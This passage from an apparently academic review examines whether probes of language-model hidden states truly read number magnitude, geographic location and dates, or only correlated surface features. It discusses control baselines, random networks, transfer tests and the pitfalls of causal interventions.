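Researchers already use such baselines for other properties. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) probed for the kind of reasoning step a model was writing, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B scored 0.937. A classifier given only the words scored 0.849, and one given only the step's position scored 0.718. Most of the probe's performance was therefore possible without hidden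 states.

Researchers need to choose the baseline's features carefully, because a number's digits and their places determine its value. A baseline that included every digit and its place could match any probe, even one that reads a genuine magnitude. The comparison can rule out only the features included in the baseline.

Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline is more informative when the test items have misleading surface cues. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed for what a user's request requires, such as looking something up or changing a record. On requests whose wording suggested the wrong answer, their probes beat the best text-only baseline by about 20 to 24 percentage points. For numbers, a similar test item is a pair such as 980.25 and 7200, in which the smaller number has more digits.

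### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also succeed by memorising its training items. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. A probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label.

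A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task may therefore reflect its greater capacity to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task does not resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so memorisation is the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity ranked a new probing method last, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states contain no information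 about random labels, which is false when a hidden state identifies the word.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks don't suit their study. They probed for how often a given letter occurs in a word, and none of the test words appeared in training. A probe that had memorised the training words would therefore do no better than chance on the test. They add that a token's identifier does not reveal its spelling, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

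This argument also applies to numbers. If the test numbers are new, a probe can't predict their random labels, so selectivity adds no information to the held-out score. Hewitt and Liang note that control accuracy depends on how many test words occurred in training. But using different words for training and testing prevents only memorisation. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that uses word length could still beat chance in Datta and colleagues' study.

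Selectivity has the same weakness with numbers. When lengths from 2 to 10 digits are equally common, a probe that uses only digit count has an R² of 0.99 for log value and about zero for random labels on new numbers, so it is almost perfectly selective. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property, but a correlated feature can produce it too.

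A better control task for numbers shuffles the values only among numbers of the same length. The label for 4521 might become 8630 but never 86. A probe that reads only length keeps its R² of 0.99 on the shuffled labels, so only a score above that level counts as evidence of anything more. Zhu and colleagues' test with a random number of the same length works in nearly the same way. Since so little room remains above 0.99, it helps to report the share of the remaining variation that the probe explains,

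(R² on real values − R² on shuffled values) / (1 − R² on shuffled values).

If the two scores are 0.998 and 0.990, this share is 0.8.

If each number appears in several sentences, all of a number's hidden states also have to go in the same set, either training or test. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) similarly kept states from the same chain of reasoning together, because such states are strongly correlated.

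### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for neural networks. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, repeats the whole analysis, and does this for B random networks. The p-value is

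p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper applies this test to BERT. Probes for whether a film review is positive did better than guessing at every layer, but they never did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the tokens' identity and survives a pass through random layers.

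How well this baseline decodes numbers depends on the tokeniser. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, found that an untrained character-level network was "surprisingly competitive" at the task. Assigning each number its own random vector failed on numbers left out of the probe's training data, because the vectors are unrelated to one another. A character-level network receives the digits in order and can pass them to the probe without having learned anything about quantity.

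Because Mistral 7B reads numbers one digit at a time, a version with random weights could score well, and the trained model would have to exceed that score. In a version of Llama 3 with random weights, every number below 1000 has its own arbitrary vector, so the held-out R² should be about zero. Beating that would show only that training arranged the numerals somehow, perhaps by frequency. A useful variant keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them, which isolates what those layers add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the hidden states as a possible baseline, but rotation doesn't change a ridge probe's score, so this baseline is no use for the probes discussed here.

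### From one notation to another

Writing numbers in different notations tests more directly for a magnitude representation. Yuchi and colleagues built 11,200 pairs of numbers, 1,400 for each length from 2 to 9 digits, and converted one number in each pair to scientific notation. Every prompt asked which number was larger. They trained ridge probes on 8,000 pairs to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the hidden state at its last token. They used another 1,600 pairs to choose the best layer and tested the probes on the remaining 1,600.

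The probe fitted to both notations had a median error of 2.3 percent on Mistral 7B, but probes fitted to one notation transferred poorly to the other, with R² values of 0.56 and 0.34. The joint score is therefore little evidence that the model encodes both notations in the same way. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, and the log value appears in the first for decimals and in the second for scientific notation. A probe with a weight of 1 on each entry recovers the value perfectly from both notations, even though the model encodes them separately. A ridge probe fitted to decimals alone gives the second entry a weight of zero, so it makes the same prediction for every number in scientific notation.

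A low R² in transfer does not prove that the codes are separate, either. Suppose there are three entries. The first contains the log value in both notations, the second contains it only for decimals, and the third only for scientific notation. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so a probe fitted to decimals puts half its weight on the first entry and half on the second. For scientific notation it then predicts half the logarithm, which is the logarithm of the number's square root, so it places 5.7 × 10² at about 24. Its predictions are in the correct order but far too low, so R² is poor. A transfer test should therefore report a rank correlation alongside R².

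In Yadav's results, the order of values carries over between kinds of quantity, such as prices and distances, better than their exact scale does. When a probe was trained on several kinds and tested on one left out of training, its R² was at most 0.46 and in one case negative. Rank correlations in transfer between kinds were still between 0.53 and 0.97.

Yuchi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the weak transfer between notations. A probe trained on only one kind of number is underdetermined: many sets of weights fit its training data, and most do not suit the other notation. They also think the 2.3 percent error was possible only because the probes had adapted to one fixed prompt. The error was 19 percent on numbers in scientific papers, where they suggest that numbers with different roles in the text may lie along different directions.

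The notation change may not have removed length as a cue. One of the study's examples converts 871.6 to 8.716 × 10², which keeps every digit. If the study converts whole numbers the same way, a typical nine-digit integer also becomes a long string, and length still rises with value. A stricter version would give every number the same count of digits before the exponent, as in 5.70 × 10² and 5.70 × 10⁸. The exponent would still indicate the order of magnitude, so the researcher would also have to score the probe separately for each exponent.

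The next table gives each model's results on Yuchi and colleagues' number-ranking test, as percentages correct. It compares a linear classifier that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt with the model's own answers, both after one worked example and after fine-tuning (further training on the task). In the last column, the fine-tuning also rewarded the model for hidden states from which a classifier could read the right answer.

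| Model | Own answer | Classifier on hidden state | Answer after fine-tuning | With classifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
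| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The gap between the first two columns overstates how much information the models fail to use. Each classifier learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while each model was given only one example. Llama 2 chose whichever position had held the right answer in that example, and it switched when the researchers swapped the example's two numbers. All the models improved with more examples. After fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs, they answered 91.6 percent correctly on average, compared with 96.4 percent for the classifiers. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 reached 94.2 percent with one example and no fine-tuning.

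Digit count is less likely to explain the ranking result than the R² values. The researchers generated pairs separately for each length, so both numbers in a pair apparently have the same order of magnitude, and digit count can't be used to tell which is larger. The first digit can usually be used instead. Two random numbers of the same length have different first digits in eight cases out of nine, so comparing first digits and guessing on ties would be right 94.4 percent of the time. The classifier for OLMo 2 scores below that, and the one for Llama 3.1 barely exceeds it. The best classifiers clearly recover more than the first digit, but comparing the first two digits would be enough to reach 99.4 percent accuracy.

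*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) examines whether a model uses the same units for arithmetic in different number formats. For each of four formats, it identifies the 1 percent of units in Llama 3.1 8B most involved in arithmetic. How strongly a problem engages the units found in one format predicts whether the model solves problems in another. The paper concludes that the formats rely on shared arithmetic circuits to different degrees. This makes a common code for value more plausible, but units that handle separate digits could produce the same result if the model first converts every format to digits.

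### Numerals that measure nothing

Some controls apply the same method to strings that have no magnitude, such as AlQuabeh and colleagues' random letter strings and Cacioli's invented words. These controls show how much of a number line the method produces by itself. But the strings differ from numerals in many ways besides magnitude, so a difference in the results is hard to attribute to magnitude.

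A closer control would keep the numeral and change its role. In "the hall seats 347 people", 347 is a quantity, while in "take bus 347" it only identifies a route. The numeral has the same digits, tokens and frequency in both. If the hidden states were ordered by size only in the first kind of sentence, the numeral's surface form could not be the reason. An equally clear order in both would be harder to interpret, because it might come from the digits or from the model computing the magnitude of every numeral it reads, even when the numeral is only a label.

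### Removing digit count statistically

When numbers differ in length, a researcher can try to subtract the effect of digit count afterwards. Cacioli entered digit count and log value into the same regression. In a common version, the researcher fits one straight line to predict the hidden states from digit count and another to predict the target from digit count, then analyses the residuals. This works only if each additional digit has the same effect.

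Suppose one entry of the hidden state depends only on how many digits a number has. It is 0 for one-digit numbers, 1 for two-digit numbers and 5 for three-digit numbers. The sample has equally many numbers of each length. The table shows this entry and the average value of the numbers before and after the adjustment.

| Digit count | Entry | Entry, adjusted | Average value | Average value, adjusted |
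|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 74 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 54.5 | −149 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 549.5 | 74 |

The adjusted entry and the adjusted value are correlated. The entry would account for 33 percent of the remaining variation in value, so a researcher might report that it encodes magnitude "beyond digit count" when it contains only digit count. The problem nearly disappears when the target is log value, because the average logarithm rises by almost the same amount with each digit. But it can return when the analysis uses distances between hidden states, or any target that is nonlinear in length.

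The remedy is to subtract from each number's activations the average for all numbers of the same length. The entry in the example then becomes zero for every number. The leading digit could still explain a probe's success. The subtraction also removes most of any real magnitude signal, because when lengths from 2 to 10 digits are equally common, only 1 percent of the variation in log value is among numbers of the same length. Finding nothing after this adjustment is therefore weak evidence against a magnitude representation.

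The overlap between digit count and log value also weakens Yadav's main conclusion, that models mostly count digits. That conclusion rests largely on probes that predicted the order of magnitude, which is digit count minus one, with an R² of about 0.98. But because digit count and log value are strongly correlated, a hidden state that contained only log value would predict digit count about as well, with an R² of 0.99 in a sample where lengths from 2 to 10 digits are equally common.

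Yadav's erasure experiment is more informative. Yadav removed selected directions from the hidden states at every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and asked the model which of two numbers was larger. Accuracy was 91 percent before removal. Removing the digit-count directions left accuracy at 90 percent for pairs of the same order of magnitude but reduced it to 62 percent for pairs of different orders. Removing the leading-digit directions reduced accuracy on same-order pairs to about 50 percent. These results fit a model that compares lengths first and leading digits second. Removing the magnitude directions reduced overall accuracy to 53 percent, but removing random directions also reduced it to 67 percent (± 15 points), and the magnitude directions nearly coincided with those for digit count. In a larger Qwen model, the separate effect of digit count was less clear.

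### A protocol for one claim

Together, these controls can test whether, at some layer of Llama 3 8B, the hidden state at a number's last token varies with the number's logarithm, whatever notation the number is written in. No study has run exactly this test.

The stimuli are several hundred whole numbers from 10 to 999, each a single token in digits, spread evenly on a log scale within each digit length. They include the pairs 99 and 100, 199 and 200, 299 and 300, and 300 and 400. Each number is written in digits, in English words, and in scientific notation with two decimals, such as 3.47 × 10². Every version appears in several sentences where the number is a quantity and several where it is a label. All versions of a number stay on the same side of the split between training and test, and the layer is chosen using separate numbers.

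One baseline is a single regression on digit count, first digit, string length, token count and frequency. A second refits the probe to values shuffled among numbers of the same length. A third repeats the analysis on 100 networks with random layers, once with the trained embeddings and once with random ones.

A transfer test fits the probe to two notations and tests it on the third, using new numbers. Reporting R² and the rank correlation separately for two-digit and three-digit numbers ensures that order of magnitude can't produce the result.

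The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only thing the hidden states contain.

| Explanation | Probe on three-digit numerals | 299–300 compared with 300–400 | 99–100 and 199–200 | Transfer within one length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log magnitude | R² near 1 | 299–300 far closer | Both very close | Correct order |
| Digit count | R² of 0 | No distance in either | Only 99–100 apart | None |
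| Leading digit | R² up to 0.98 | About equally far apart | Both apart | Only if "three" and 3 share a code |
| Separate digits | R² up to about 0.99 | 299–300 farther apart | Both far apart | Only if the model converts words to digits |
| Frequency | Depends on how frequency varies with value | 299–300 probably farther, since 300 and 400 are both round | Both probably apart, since 100 and 200 are round | Follows the frequency of the new form |

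Transfer between numerals and number words can't by itself establish that a probe reads magnitude, because the model may convert the words to digits. Llama 3.1 appears to turn "August" into an 8, and it could likewise turn "three hundred forty-seven" into 347. Comparing pairs of numbers helps separate magnitude from digits, since 299 and 300 are almost equal but differ in every digit, while 300 and 400 are much further apart but differ in only one.

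A mixed result is likely. If the probe transfers well among numbers with the same number of digits, but 299 lies farther from 300 than 400 does, the hidden states contain either a decodable magnitude or digits from which a probe can reconstruct one, but their arrangement follows the digits. If 299 and 300 are close and the probe still fails to transfer, the model may have a magnitude scale for numerals that other notations do not share. The results would support the claim as stated only if numbers close in value were also close in the hidden states and the probe transferred successfully.

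## Are the maps of places and dates found in models open to the same doubt?

A numeral's length indicates its rough size, but nothing in the name "Lille" shows a latitude, and nothing in "Cleopatra" shows a date. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) recovered coordinates and dates from the hidden states for names of places, people and works. They took this as evidence that language models learn a coherent picture of the world and not just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". Digit count can't explain their maps, but names have other properties that vary with place and time, such as their spelling and language, how famous they are, which country a place belongs to, and which words they tend to occur with.

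### Six sets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark collected three sets of names with coordinates and three with dates. They ran each name through the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and through smaller Pythia models. At every layer they fitted a ridge probe to the hidden state at the name's last token. R² on held-out names rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

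Spelling is the easiest alternative explanation to test. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) fitted regressions to the same training names, using counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name instead of the hidden states. The table compares the R² values.

| Names | Number | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
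| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Some names contain clues to their location. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The US set includes ZIP codes, whose first digit runs from 0 in the northeast to 9 in the west. Even so, the probe on the 70B model explains 77 percent of the variation in location that spelling doesn't explain among world places, and 75 percent among US places.

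For New York City, the models' scores are no better than spelling alone can explain. The confidence interval for spelling alone runs from 0.29 to 0.37. The largest model's score falls inside it, and the smallest model's falls below. A probe could get these scores from the borough names and numbers in the strings, so they don't support Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities. Garg's baseline probably understates how much spelling can predict, because it learns only from the training names, while a language model learns naming patterns from far more text.

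### A probe that uses only the country

Suppose the hidden state has an entry for each country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. These entries don't encode where the countries are, since a French place is as far from a Belgian place in them as from one in New Zealand. But a probe can use the average latitude and longitude of each country's training places as its weights. It would then put every French place near 47° north and 2° east. Lille is about 400 km north of that latitude and Marseille about 400 km south of it, so the errors would be small on a map of the world.

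Barenholtz (2026) calculated in *World Properties without World Models* that predicting each place from its country's average gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. That is higher than Llama 2 70B's 0.91, so the published score alone can't show that the hidden states contain anything finer than country membership. Digit count causes the same problem for number lines. However, the name "Lille" doesn't reveal its country the way 4521 reveals its digit count, so the model must have learned that Lille is in France.

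Gurnee and Tegmark described this problem themselves. To test for it, they left out whole blocks of names, such as one country or one century, when training the probe, then measured the proximity error on the missing block. For each name, this error is the share of other names that the probe places closer to that name's true position than it places the name itself. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the errors for Llama 2 70B.

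| Names | Block left out | Error with block in training | Error with block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Random guessing is a lenient standard here. If the hidden states only encoded each country separately, the probe would have no weight for a country missing from its training data and would put all that country's places at one central point. With places spread evenly over a disc and all the others placed correctly, that would give an error of about 0.29. The error of 0.164 for world places is clearly better, so the hidden states must contain something that a missing country shares with other countries. The probes tended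 to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a learned map, because overlapping yes-or-no features for larger regions could also produce it. Date predictions hardly got worse when a century was missing, but most missing centuries have neighbours on both sides, and texts use much of the same vocabulary for people from adjacent centuries.

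Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, and the probes for every model and word embedding then did worse than always guessing the average position. For Llama 2 7B, R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left out one at a time, R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19. These tests are harsh, since a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes almost absent from its training data. But if the model represented longitude along a single straight direction, the probe should have been able to extrapolate.

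Country membership can't be the whole explanation either. A probe that used only country would score zero on the US places, which all lie in one country, but the Llama 2 probes reached 0.80 to 0.86. Those probes could, however, be relying on which US state a place is in. Barenholtz also compared places within each country by subtracting the country's average from both the predicted and true positions. For Llama 2 7B, the remaining correlation was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But after he removed everything in the hidden states that country membership could predict, a newly fitted probe reached 0.55 and 0.53. The first probe apparently missed the finer information because getting the country right accounts for nearly all of the score.

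Barenholtz makes a similar but weaker argument about dates. Knowing a person's century is enough to predict their date with an R² of almost 1, and no model ordered people well within a century. But a century is a rounded date, so sorting people into the right centuries amounts to a coarse timeline. Llama 2 7B's median error was 95 years, and a probe that imprecise could hardly order people who died in the same century.

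Newer models' answers are similarly coarse. In *GPSBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about GPS coordinates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right country in 96.8 percent of cases but the right city in 23.0 percent.

### Maps from word counts

Places in the same region share languages, climates and institutions, so texts mention them alongside similar words. Static word embeddings such as GloVe learn each word's vector only from the words that occur near it, so they show how much geography a model can learn from these similarities alone. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that the language models of its time encoded little more geography than Word2Vec, a static method from 2013.

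Those models were small. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) probed models from a few million parameters up to Llama 2 and found that R² rises steadily with size. Probes made smaller errors in countries whose names occur more often in the training text, while a place's population made no difference. Errors fell on every continent as models grew, but the differences between countries widened in relative terms. Frequency therefore affects how accurately a probe places a name, but that doesn't mean it supplies the position. The rise with size fits either explanation, since a larger model could learn better associations or a better map.

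Barenholtz repeated the world-places and historical-figures analyses with static vectors. GloVe has vectors only for words, so he averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Wikipedia2Vec has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name can have different vectors. The table covers the names that have an article vector.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
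|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

In the GloVe vectors, the names of eastern places are closer to words in British spelling, such as "learnt" and "organising", and the names of western places are closer to "purdue" and "anaheim". A probe can combine many such associations into a rough position, even though none of these words specifies a coordinate.

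Barenholtz's conclusion that the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates holds for R² but not for median error, which is twice as large for the article vectors. R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh much better precision elsewhere. The article vectors also have the advantages that the right place or person is already identified and that they derive from Wikipedia, the source of the names. As Barenholtz says, they show what fixed associations can achieve and are not a fair competitor to a language model.

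Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts produce maps at all. They start from the association between two words,

log( P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ),

where P(i, j) is how often the words occur near each other and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs. It is zero if the words meet only as often as chance predicts. In Wikipedia, the association between two months or two years depends mainly on the time between them and falls off roughly exponentially. Word embeddings reproduce such associations through the similarity of their vectors. Since every month then has the same relation to its neighbours, the months form a circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve.

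Karkada and colleagues prove that positions along each principal component follow a wave. For an exponential fall-off, the amplitude of the nth wave is

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²) ),

where kₙ is its frequency and σ measures how slowly the association fades with distance. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes, so the first few components give a coarse layout and later ones add detail. A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate a straight scale of years or degrees, although no single direction contains one. This may be why probes failed on missing continents, because a sum of waves fitted to one region need not continue correctly into the next.

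The same slow patterns appear for the US states in word embeddings and in the language model Gemma 2 2B, but surface features affect these maps too. In Gemma, the first principal component, along which the hidden states vary most, separated two-token state names such as West Virginia and New York from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left that component out of their maps. Gemma also has similar hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 because its tokenizer splits years into digits.

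### An artifact, or a map with a humble origin?

The probe may construct the map itself, using only associations from the model. *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about general intelligence, supports this possibility by showing that a linear probe recovered a world map from an untrained network whose input contained noisy coordinates. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that training built a map. But place names aren't noisy coordinates, so a language model must learn something in training that connects the name to a position.

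Distortions in the maps are better evidence for this view. In the word embeddings of Karkada and colleagues, the curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses at unusual length. The curve follows association rather than elapsed time where the two differ.

The other answer is that word counts reflect real geography. People write about neighbouring places together because they are neighbours, and a system that learns only from text has no more direct access to location. An experiment by Karkada and colleagues supports this. They erased all the information about which months occur near each other in text, and the months still formed a circle, because words such as "ski" and "hurricane" also vary with the season. They explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many words at once. Because so many words support the arrangement, it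 is more than a by-product of a few frequent word pairs.

Starting from word counts also doesn't limit what a model can learn later. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), which studied how small models link words to descriptions of a scene, found that progress followed co-occurrence at first but later departed from it. Barenholtz also doesn't claim that language models have no map.

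The map's distortions matter more than its origin, because whether a hidden state is a representation depends on what it varies with, not on how the model acquired it. A decisive test would use places whose associations suggest the wrong location, as Barenholtz proposes. Cayenne, for example, is a French-speaking city on the coast of South America. A map of associations should place it too close to France, while a map of locations should place it near Suriname and Brazil. Until someone runs such a test on many places, the evidence supports a coarse map that is reliable for regions and countries, but it doesn't settle whether location or association determines the finer positions.

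### One attribute standing in for another

A place also has a population and an area, and a person has a birth year and a year of death. A probe for one attribute may therefore succeed by detecting another. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, tested this in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. They asked questions such as "What is the area of Texas?" and used partial least squares to find the directions that predict each attribute. They tested every probe on every attribute, using 402 people and 777 places.

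In Wikidata, area correlates with population at about 0.57. If a probe for area read only area, its predictions should correlate with population no more strongly than that. Takagi and colleagues found that some attributes were correlated at least as strongly in the models as in the data, and conclude that models amplify real-world correlations. A probe trained on the year people started work even predicted their birth years better than the probe trained on birth years did.

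To separate two attributes, they used partial correlation. For a prediction ŷ, its target y and a rival attribute z, this is

r(ŷ, y | z) = (r(ŷ, y) − r(ŷ, z) · r(y, z)) / √( (1 − r(ŷ, z)²) · (1 − r(y, z)²) ).

When Takagi and colleagues controlled for area, the population probe in Llama 3.1 8B still correlated above 0.7 with population. The area probe correlated below 0.6 with area when they controlled for population, and above 0.4 with population when they controlled for area. Population thus affects the area probe more than area affects the population probe. They suggest that models store common facts more strongly and that rarer facts get mixed up with the common ones.

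They report a similar imbalance between birth year and the start of work, but those figures are sensitive to small changes in the underlying correlations because the two attributes correlate at 0.98 in Wikidata. If a probe's predictions correlate at 0.80 with birth year and 0.79 with the start of work, the partial correlation with birth year, controlling for the start of work, is 0.21. Changing the 0.79 to 0.78 raises it to 0.29.

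The prompts may also have contributed to the overlap. When the researchers tested the start-of-work probe on birth years, the prompt asked for the birth year, so the probe may have read the answer the model was about to give. But this can't explain all of the overlap, because the average correlation across different attributes in Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.25 to 0.21 when the prompt contained just the name.

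In a second experiment, Takagi and colleagues put questions and answers about other people or places before the real question. The more examples they included, the more closely the model's answer followed the examples' average, even after they controlled for the correct answer. Smaller models' answers shifted more. With eight examples, the value a probe read from the hidden state at the final question mark also shifted. In larger models, this internal shift carried over less to the answer.

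The added numbers can be informative, although Takagi and colleagues call them irrelevant. One prompt lists the areas of four other places, all between 120 and 135, before a question about the area of Sapporo. Someone unsure of the answer could sensibly guess a similar value, just as people in number-line tasks may shift uncertain estimates toward the average they expect. The shift may therefore be reasonable, but it means a probe for Sapporo's area partly measures the other numbers in the prompt.

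## Does the model use the structure that a probe finds?

A probe only reads the hidden state. To find out whether a model relies on what the probe reads, researchers change the hidden state during a run and check whether the answer changes. The result can be misleading, because the answer may change if the intervention damages something unrelated, or stay the same if the quantity is stored in a form or place that the intervention missed.

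### Swapping, pushing and erasing

To swap a hidden state, a researcher runs the model on two questions and copies the state from one run, the donor, into the other. Suppose the model is given 17 + 35, but answers 71 after a state is copied in from 17 + 54. The copied state then carried information that distinguishes the two questions. That information could be the quantity 54, the digits 5 and 4, or the finished sum.

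Copying only part of the state narrows this down. Juan and colleagues trained a set of 22 directions in Gemma 4 12B for this purpose and swapped only the state's position along them:

new state = h + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh).

The columns of R are the directions, and Rᵀh lists how far the state h lies along each. The formula replaces those 22 values and leaves the part of h perpendicular to the directions unchanged. After the swap, the model wrote the donor's complete answer in 69 to 86 percent of cases.

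A push adds a multiple of one direction d to the state, giving h + α · d. It tests whether the direction influences the answer, but not which property of the answer the direction controls. Erasing removes the variation along a direction. *Steering the Language Axis*, a study of how models keep languages apart, gives the formula

new state = h − ((h − μ) · d) d,

where μ is the average state and d has length 1. (*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses it together with random pushes of matched length.) If the model gets worse, it needed something along d. That need not be the quantity the researcher had in mind, since erasing a digit-count direction also removes most of the information about log value.

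### Ruling out mere disturbance

Almost any large change to a hidden state can alter an answer, so researchers compare changes along the probe's direction with changes of the same size along random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the probe's, and hidden states mostly hardly vary along it. It therefore controls fairly for the size of the change but is a weak test of the direction. Juan and colleagues drew their random directions from those along which real states vary. For a claim about magnitude, a direction for digit count or leading digit would be a stricter control.

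Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how a random baseline can mislead. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions hardly changed the answer. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so the model depended on that constant level, and the neurons apparently held nothing specific to any one capital.

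The effect of a push also depends on its strength. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, set the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length, because the same push can be weak in one model and strong in another. Cacioli's pushes in early and late layers are hard to compare for a similar reason. Wu and colleagues also required that a push towards Paris, for example, favour Paris over Tokyo, that a push towards Tokyo do the reverse, and that random pushes do neither. The effect grew with strength, peaked, and then shrank as strong pushes degraded the output. Testing only one strength could therefore miss a real effect or find only degraded output.

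Predicting the direction of the change in advance helps, but it is not always enough. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) predicted whether changing one of two neurons would make a model favour 17 over 23 or the reverse. The prediction held for 70 of 72 doses. However, the matched control for one of the neurons also moved the preference in the predicted direction in 20 of 36 cases, though by less.

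A test is much harder to pass by accident if it predicts the exact size of the change. If a researcher shifts the model's state for 347 until the probe's output is 352, the answer to 347 + 200 should change from 547 to 552. An answer of 600 would show only that the shift disturbed the computation. Levy and Geva set exact targets like this, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted any larger number as a success.

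An intervention can change the output exactly as predicted without showing how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping parts of states often produces combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose all natural states lie within distance 1 of the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies about 1.41 from the origin. Later layers may respond to such a state through connections that ordinary text never activates.

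Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden connections of this kind in four models. When they trained directions to make swaps succeed, most of the successes on a pronoun task ran through the planted connections. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30 percent in one test that excluded the most obvious directions from the search. Directions optimised for success therefore need more checking than plain swaps. Liu and Chen's check can also miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range.

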